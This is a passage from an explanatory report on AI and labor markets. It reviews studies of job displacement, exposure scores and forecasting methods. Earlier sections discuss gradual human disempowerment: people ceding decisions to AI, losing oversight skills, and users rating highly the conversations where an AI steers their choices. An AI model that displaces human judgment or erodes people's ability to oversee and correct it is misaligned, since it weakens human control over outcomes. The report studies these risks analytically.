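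Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The first step filtered out purely technical use, and help with technical tasks does not count as action distortion. So an employee who let Claude make every technical choice in a project would hardly show up in these figures.

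The ratings are also approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, partly because the kind of users who rate conversations may have changed.

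Users gave conversations with this potential more positive ratings than average. Employee satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of human influence, because adjusters might be happy with an AI that does their thinking for them.

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment through competition. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams outperform people working alone, even when their work doesn't reflect their human members' values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want. The study doesn't test this. It covers consumer chats with one company's AI and looks at each conversation separately, whereas the claims office would use a business system over many months. Sharma and colleagues also describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural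 than the problem they measured.

### How fast do institutions lose their abilities?

The adjusters' loss of skills is a small example of a process that *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes for whole governments. The paper's scenario is set around 2049, when AI can match people's general abilities. Governments focus on visible crises, leave more and more decisions to AI because people are slow, and eventually lose the ability to challenge it.

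Sahoo proposes five observable signs of a loss of human influence. Three are fairly easy to record: how much longer people take to make a decision than AI does, how long experts in preventing problems stay in their jobs, and how often people challenge the AI's recommendations. The last measure has the same flaw as the rejection rate, since it also falls when the AI improves. The other two signs, how well institutions coordinate without AI and whether policy drifts from what voters endorse, would need much more precise definitions to be measured.

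The paper also puts a speed on the decline:

*next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)*

An institution that delegates everything and never practices loses 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. Sahoo finds that at these rates the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, though other plausible rates give 8 to 50 years.

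The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo claims that people lose 10% to 20% of a cognitive skill each month, but cites an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is about remembering words for seconds and argues against decay. Sahoo also converts a monthly loss of 5% to 15% into an annual loss of 8% to 12%, but losing even 5% a month compounds to a 46% loss over a year. In a test against the US federal budget, Sahoo treats $150 billion of prevention spending in 2007 as about 86% of the total. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share was under 6%.

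Sahoo's equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and any steady loss will eventually cross any threshold. Sahoo takes some reassurance from finding a point of no return at every rate tested, but the equation's design explains that result. The idea that unused skills fade is still reasonable, and an organization could measure how fast its own fade by repeating the switch-off test every year. If clerks took 24 minutes per invoice one year and 26 the next, they would have lost about 8% of their speed.

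### Do owners and managers gain what workers lose?

Replacing staff with AI may give more control to the people who remain. The finance director used to rely on 50 people who each interpreted the payment rules a little differently and could quietly ignore a bad one. The software applies the rules as written. Influence has moved from the workers to the director, so a human still holds it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which may prefer AI they control to human officials because it won't build its own power base or challenge their authority.

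A single score for human influence would not show influence shifting from many people to a few. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 to 1 and states that it doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. If one director gains the influence that ten clerks lose, the score might not change, even though most of the people involved have less say than before.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners and managers would keep their gains, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly, as England's landed aristocracy found during the Industrial Revolution. The example supports only part of their case, because the aristocrats lost power to human entrepreneurs.

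### Delegation that extends human reach

Handing work to AI can also help people get what they want, as with the accounts department's search for old duplicate payments, which nobody had time to do by hand. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost little if they have satellite navigation.

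That holds only while people can notice when something goes wrong and change the goals. An organization can test whether they still can. The finance director, for example, could withdraw the automatic approval rule and see what happens. If checking an invoice for approval takes four minutes, 3,000 invoices would take 200 hours a month, a little more than one clerk's time. Doing all of the AI's work by hand would take 3,200 hours a month, or 20 full-time people. The department could therefore take back its decisions with little extra labor, even though it could no longer do all the work by hand. The claims office would have the opposite problem, because its staff are still there but may no longer be able to judge the AI's proposals.

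### Does past automation settle the question?

Machines have replaced people at particular tasks for more than two centuries, and people still run companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it can also take over the judgment around an automated task, such as deciding what a calculator should calculate. Korinek and McKelvey similarly argue that the need for human time and attention limited how much earlier advances in computing affected the economy, whereas AI may replace the labor itself.

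Past automation isn't entirely reassuring either. Chin and colleagues argue that people and groups could already lose some control to technology far less capable than today's AI. If a bank's simple scoring program turns down a customer who can't find anyone to overrule it, the customer has lost some influence, although the bank's managers have not.

Hiring data can help show whether institutions will keep needing people. If hiring falls in one occupation after another and no new demand appears, workers will have less bargaining power, even in offices where a person still signs every decision.

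## How well can the indicators forecast a transition?

A useful forecast specifies an outcome and a date. Anyone can later check "Employment in this occupation will fall by at least 20% within three years" against official statistics, whereas "AI will transform accounting" is too vague to be proven wrong.

### Choosing the event

A fall of 20% in three years is about 7% a year, which many employers could manage through attrition, but it is still a demanding threshold. The 25 hard-hit occupations that Goldman Sachs examined lost an average of 25% of their jobs in five years, which is only 16% in three years at a steady pace. The Stanford payroll study found an 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, which would also miss the threshold. But the shortfall relative to less exposed occupations was 19%, so a forecast of a 20% relative fall would have been nearly right.

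The choice of event also determines which indicator looks good. The table shows how well two indicators from the accounts department forecast three possible events. The indicators are heavy use of AI in the first year and the absence of layoff notices.

| Event | When it happened | Heavy AI use in year 1 | No layoff notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does at least 30% of the work | Year 2 | Correct, a year ahead | Missed it |
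| Employment falls by at least 20% | Year 3 | Correct, two years ahead | Missed it |
| A mass layoff | Never | False alarm | Correct |

We can infer little from any of these events about what happens to the workers. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and found that those whose occupations declined lost at most about 2% to 5% of their earnings on average. Even a perfect forecast of which occupations will shrink could therefore do badly at predicting which workers will become poor.

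### What one warning is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 occupations will lose a fifth of their jobs within three years, and that an indicator flags 70% of those occupations and 20% of the other 900. It flags 70 occupations correctly and 180 wrongly, so 28% of the 250 flagged occupations will lose a fifth of their jobs.

The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

*new odds = old odds × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)*

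If 100 of 1,000 occupations are shrinking, the odds that any one of them is shrinking are 1 to 9. An indicator that flags 70% of shrinking occupations and 20% of the others multiplies those odds by 3.5, so a flagged occupation has a 28% chance of shrinking. If a second, independent indicator of the same quality also flags it, the chance rises to about 58%, because both indicators flag 49 of the 100 shrinking occupations and 36 of the other 900.

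A 10% base rate may be too high, because few of even the hard-hit occupations shrank that fast. If only 20 of the 1,000 occupations were going to shrink by a fifth, an occupation with one warning would have a 7% chance of being among them, and an occupation with two would have a 20% chance. Those odds could justify advising students to learn a second skill, but not closing a college's accounting program.

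Most research on AI and jobs doesn't provide the two rates this calculation needs. LinkUp looked back at companies that had laid people off, so it counted hits but not false alarms. Studies of payrolls and postings estimate an average effect across many occupations, which doesn't show how often a fall in one occupation is followed by a larger fall. McKinsey's surveys come closer, since at most 44% of the workforce cuts respondents expected seem to have happened.

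### When two warnings have one cause

Two indicators are not independent if the same thing can trigger both. Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, which can reduce both a bank's job postings and its hiring of young analysts. A fall in one therefore does not confirm that AI caused the fall in the other.

Suppose each indicator still gives 180 false alarms, but interest rates cause 90 of them, in the same occupations for both indicators. Each indicator's other 90 false alarms are unrelated to the other's, so they overlap in only about 10 occupations. The number of occupations that both indicators wrongly flag then rises from 36 to about 100.

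| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Occupations that both flag wrongly | Chance of a real fall when both give a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 58% |
| A quarter | 66 | 42% |
| Half | 100 | 33% |

If half of the false alarms have a common cause, the second warning raises the chance only from 28% to 33%.

Several hiring measures probably share causes. The New York Fed found that postings for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT existed, and Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the fall in young people's employment to interest rates. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) note that young people's employment showed similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Generative AI can't have caused those declines, so this indicator has given at least two false alarms.

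It makes sense to combine measures that fail for different reasons. A rise in automated use together with a fall in hiring is better evidence of a transition than falls in both postings and hiring, even if each measure is equally accurate on its own. Higher interest rates can reduce both postings and hiring, but they have little direct effect on whether a support team's AI system answers complaints without help.

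### What "no effect" leaves open

Studies can also miss an effect that exists. Many have compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no clear difference. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss those results rule out.

Meng and Chen began with surveys of how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed US adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. By their estimates, then, an hour of use saves about 21 minutes. Meng and Chen assumed that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. They then calculated how far employment in exposed occupations would fall if employers turned every saved minute into fewer jobs, a scenario they call "full conversion". Finally, they checked whether each study's margin of error was narrow enough to exclude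 a fall of that size.

Two of Meng and Chen's comparisons use household survey data to re-create earlier work by the Budget Lab at Yale and by Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the Stanford study. The third uses official employment statistics for 686 occupations and shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure. The last column follows from the limits Meng and Chen report.

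| Comparison | Estimated effect on employment | 95% confidence interval | Effect under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −4.9% to +7.9% | About −4.5% |
| Chandar design, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.8% to +6.5% | About −3.7% |
| 686 occupations, May 2022 to May 2025 | −0.7% | −2.2% to +0.8% | −1.2% to −1.4% |

In all three cases, the interval includes full conversion, so employers could have cut a job for every job's worth of time saved and these studies would still have found no clear effect. Meng and Chen express the same result as a response per unit of AI time. The Budget Lab comparison allows a response of up to 0.39, where full conversion would be 0.36, and the Chandar comparison allows up to 0.45, where full conversion would be 0.35. In an economy with 160 million jobs, 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours is equivalent to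 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. The estimates don't suggest job cuts on that scale, since two of the three are slightly positive, but they don't rule them out.

Unemployment is even less sensitive. Massenkoff and McCrory could have detected a rise of about 1 percentage point in the most exposed quarter of workers. Meng and Chen assume that roughly a quarter of lost jobs lead to unemployment, and that about 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. On those assumptions, the number of people unemployed at any time averages less than 3% of all the jobs lost up to then, so average losses would have to reach about 36% of the exposed group's jobs before unemployment rose by 1 point. That result is extreme, because people would take much longer to find work if losses were close to that large. Still, a stable unemployment rate is weak evidence against job losses when most people who lose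 jobs soon find others.

The Danish study of chatbots is more informative. Meng and Chen calculate from it that job losses among young workers were at most about a third of the time chatbots saved, if people whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots saved as much time as other users. The study therefore rules out that all the saved time turned into job losses, at least in Danish workplaces up to 2024.

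These limits depend on assumptions that Meng and Chen chose after seeing the results. One version of the Budget Lab comparison seemed to exclude full conversion until they increased the number of simulations from 499 to almost two million. The assumption that AI use rises in proportion to exposure matters more. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, use rose only about a quarter as steeply as this assumes. If the same holds for individual occupations, full conversion would lower employment in the Budget Lab's exposed group by only about 1% relative to the others, and the study would have had almost no chance of detecting it. The surveys also rely on workers' reports of their own AI use, so they would miss much of the work done by a system like the accounts department's, which processes invoices without anyone opening a chat window.

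### Losses recorded first, new work later

Studies can also make losses look larger than they are. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that official statistics record the jobs technology removes sooner than the jobs it creates. A company that already has a payroll and customers can use AI to cut costs at once, and the cuts appear in its next wage report. Someone who uses AI to start a company may work unpaid for a year, then hire a contractor, and only later put anyone on a payroll. If the work is new, the government may also have no occupation code for it.

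The historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. US firms that existed before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978, while firms that started in 1978 or later had 45.7 million employees by 1998, or 42% of the total. The firms that started in a typical year together still had about 80% of their original jobs five years later. These totals don't show that computers caused the growth, because older firms close and new ones replace them in any period.

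Comparing industries is a better test. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had extra job losses at older firms equal to 5% of their 1978 employment, and extra gains at new firms of less than 1%. By 1998, the extra losses were 9.4% and the extra gains 5.9%. The early loss is statistically clear, so there is good evidence that losses came first. The margins of error for 1998 are larger than the estimates, so the evidence that new firms later made up for the losses is weak.

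Esposito and Zhang also simulated an economy in which AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a business takes less effort. If the improvement arrives all at once and existing companies need time to find more customers, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and recover in about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which they think is closer to the actual pace, hours fall by at most 0.23%. When they assumed that statistics record new work one to three years late on average, the measured fall grew to between 0.6% and 1.0%, and the measured recovery came up to five years after the real one. In an economy with 160 million jobs, a loss equivalent to about 370,000 jobs would look like a loss of 1 million to 1.6 million.

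To track both sides, they propose a *net reinstatement ratio*:

*paid hours in new activities ÷ paid hours that automation removed from existing work*

A ratio above 1 means that new work uses more hours than automation has removed. A historical comparison of employment in job titles that first appeared between 1990 and 2018 with losses in shrinking occupations gave a ratio of 1.09. That figure counts an occupation as losing jobs if it grew more slowly than total employment. Counting only actual falls in employment gave 2.92. Neither version isolates losses caused by automation, and a ratio for AI would also need an estimate of how many hours people would have worked without it.

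The ratio would have to include work that payroll records miss. The number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Most of those businesses are part-time, and nothing shows that AI caused the increase. Esposito and Zhang also cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI is most useful to founders. Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, which recruits people to help train AI models and so has an interest in evidence that AI creates work outside ordinary payrolls.

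Job postings and payrolls in exposed occupations tend to overstate the fall in total employment because they miss jobs created elsewhere. This matters much less when forecasting a single occupation, because jobs at a new software company don't replace lost clerical posts. These indicators can also understate losses, because posts that employers drop before advertising them may never appear in any record.

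In Esposito and Zhang's data for 72 industries, neither job losses at existing workplaces nor gains at new ones were clearly linked to AI exposure by the first quarter of 2026. Their model predicts this if AI spreads gradually, but they point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

### Online discussion as an early warning

People often discuss a technology before their employers adopt it, so what they write online might change before hiring does. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, tested this idea for 13 groups of occupations. They measured how much discussion on Reddit and in news articles connected language models with each group, then compared this with Indeed's index of job postings and with job start and end dates from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles. They report that discussion predicted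 changes in employment one to seven months ahead.

Only two of their four methods test prediction. The first is a Granger causality test, which checks whether past discussion improves a forecast based only on the outcome's own past. For the second, they estimated an equation from ten months of data, used it to forecast the outcome one or three months later, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. The other two methods compare the careers of people in AI-related jobs with everyone else's, one using a regression and the other using the shapes of two trends.

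The method was therefore tested on months that the equation had not used, but the analysis covers only the 25 months from June 2022 to June 2024. That allows at most 15 forecasts for each outcome, and each equation rests on just ten observations. With 13 groups of occupations, four outcomes, two kinds of discussion and seven possible delays, there are 728 combinations to test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 36 would look significant by chance.

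The results don't form a clear pattern either. Discussion predicted job postings after one month for health care, but only after five months for computer occupations, where people use AI far more. For education, one part of the paper gives a delay of about seven months and another gives one month. The signal is also hard to act on because a surge of discussion could come before either a rise or a fall in hiring.

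More than a year of newer postings existed by the time the study appeared in November 2025. Collecting the matching Reddit posts and applying the same equations to the newer data would be a much stronger test.

### How earlier forecasts from exposure scores fared

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder scored hundreds of occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily companies could move them abroad. Adam Ozimek checked the results a decade later in Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears*. Of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations with data, 15 had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Together, the 26 occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Data entry jobs declined, for instance, while actuary jobs grew.

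The index was right about the direction for 42% of those occupations. Whether that made it useful depends on how many other occupations shrank. If only 20% did, occupations with high scores were about twice as likely to decline, but if 42% did, a high score had no predictive value. Either way, the index was a poor guide to the number of jobs lost, because it measured which jobs companies could move abroad without accounting for whether they would find them worth moving.

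In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known estimate of how many jobs could be automated. They and other researchers judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgments to 702. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Because they were estimating what technology could do, and did not forecast how many jobs would disappear or when, the estimate can't be properly scored against what happened. Thirteen years later, job losses are nowhere near 47%, and unemployment is about 4%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still describes the estimate as the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to computerization.

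The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes checkable forecasts for each occupation. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that these forecasts often get the direction right but have understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. Retail sales employment, which the bureau expected to stay stable, began to fall after 2014.

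New forecasts based on exposure have the same gap between what AI could do and what employers will do. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates that agents will displace about 58,000 positions if 10% of the exposed work turns into job losses. At 50%, the same method would give 290,000. The paper acknowledges that this rate is its least certain input and that no precedent exists for estimating it. An exposure score can help rank occupations by risk, but the size of the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed rate.

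### Live forecasts in 2026

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes forecasts that anyone will be able to check. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. It combines their forecasts by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus says the tournament behind the hub has 93 questions on employment, pay, education and AI use. The questions about occupations will be settled using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual employment estimates.

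The table shows Metaculus' forecasts on 5 December 2026 for the change in employment since 2025. The forecasters as a group see a 50% chance that the result will fall between the low and high figures.

| Group and year | Low | Median | High | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US employment, 2030 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% | 42 |
| Software developers, 2027 | −6.5% | −1.4% | +2.5% | 42 |
| Software developers, 2030 | −21.9% | −6.7% | +5.3% | 45 |
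| Financial specialists, 2030 | −14.3% | −3.3% | +4.1% | 36 |
| Registered nurses, 2030 | +0.3% | +7.7% | +17.9% | 43 |

By these figures, there is slightly more than a one in four chance that the number of software developers will fall by at least 20% in five years. For financial specialists, the chance is less than one in four.

Metaculus also asks what would happen if AI stopped improving. In that case, the median forecast for total US employment in 2030 is a rise of 0.9% instead of a fall of 0.9%. Further AI progress therefore seems to account for a difference of almost 2 percentage points, or about 3 million jobs. This estimate is rough because different people answered the two questions, and a world in which AI stagnates might differ in other ways.

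Forecasters can use any evidence they like. The hub shows them exposure scores, including one based on Anthropic's usage data, and a measure of how easily workers could change jobs. Their forecasts sometimes depart from the exposure scores. They expect only a mild decline in the number of teachers, who have high exposure, because they think parents and schools will want people in classrooms. They expect robots to displace some warehouse workers, who have low exposure. One professional forecaster argues that change will be slow, noting that even the number of photo processors took five years to halve.

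The forecasts have become less pessimistic. When Metaculus launched the hub, its forecasters expected employment in the three most vulnerable occupations (software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services) to fall by an average of 17.2% by 2035. The current medians average a 9.6% fall. AI improved rapidly in the meantime, so the forecasters may have concluded that employers respond slowly. But new people have also joined, and each question has only a few dozen forecasters, so a change in who takes part can move the median.

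Karger and colleagues surveyed selected groups between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. The economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, they expected participation to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

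The respondents disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better measures of AI's abilities would therefore settle only a small part of the argument. Economists who expected little change relied on past growth rates and on how long electricity and computers took to affect productivity, while those who expected fast growth thought AI would lead to scientific breakthroughs. Indicators that link AI use to hiring within the same firms would address this disagreement more directly.

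The participation rate is also slow to reflect absorption. The accounts department could lose all twenty workers without changing it, as long as they found other jobs or kept looking for work.

### When AI changes faster than the data

Any forecast based on past data assumes that the relationship it relies on will continue. Suppose that from 2023 to 2025, junior hiring fell by 2% for every 10 percentage points of work that AI took over, because people still had to check everything it did. A forecaster who expected AI's share to rise by 40 points would predict an 8% fall. If AI then became reliable enough to need little checking, each 10 points might reduce hiring by 6%. Hiring would then fall by 24%, three times the forecast, even if the forecaster had measured AI use perfectly.

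Thresholds make forecasting even harder. In Fofanah's simulation, employers dismissed nobody until AI became clearly cheaper than people. Someone with data only from before that point would have concluded that cheaper AI doesn't cause layoffs, and more data from that period would not have corrected the mistake.

The Danish study and Raymond and Dillon's study describe tools that are already old, since their data end before most companies began using agents. Exposure scores also become outdated. Anthropic's scores rely on judgments from early 2023 about what a language model could speed up, so they miss any task that AI learned to do later, even if people now often use AI for it. This had caused little error by early 2026, when 97% of the tasks in Claude's logs had been rated at least partly feasible in 2023, but the problem will grow as AI improves.

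Forecasters who rely more on recent data get noisier estimates. Cao and colleagues' ten-month windows would adapt quickly to a new kind of AI, but an estimate from ten months of data has about twice the margin of error of one from forty. Today, though, a forty-month estimate would mix data on the first chatbots with data on agents that can work for hours.

Noticing that the relationship between an indicator and junior hiring has broken is easier than predicting when it will break. A forecaster could publish a range for junior hiring each quarter that should contain the result 80% of the time. If the relationship still held and the quarters were independent, three misses in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The forecaster would then have good reason to abandon the old estimate, but it would already have been wrong for nine months, plus the time the data took to arrive.
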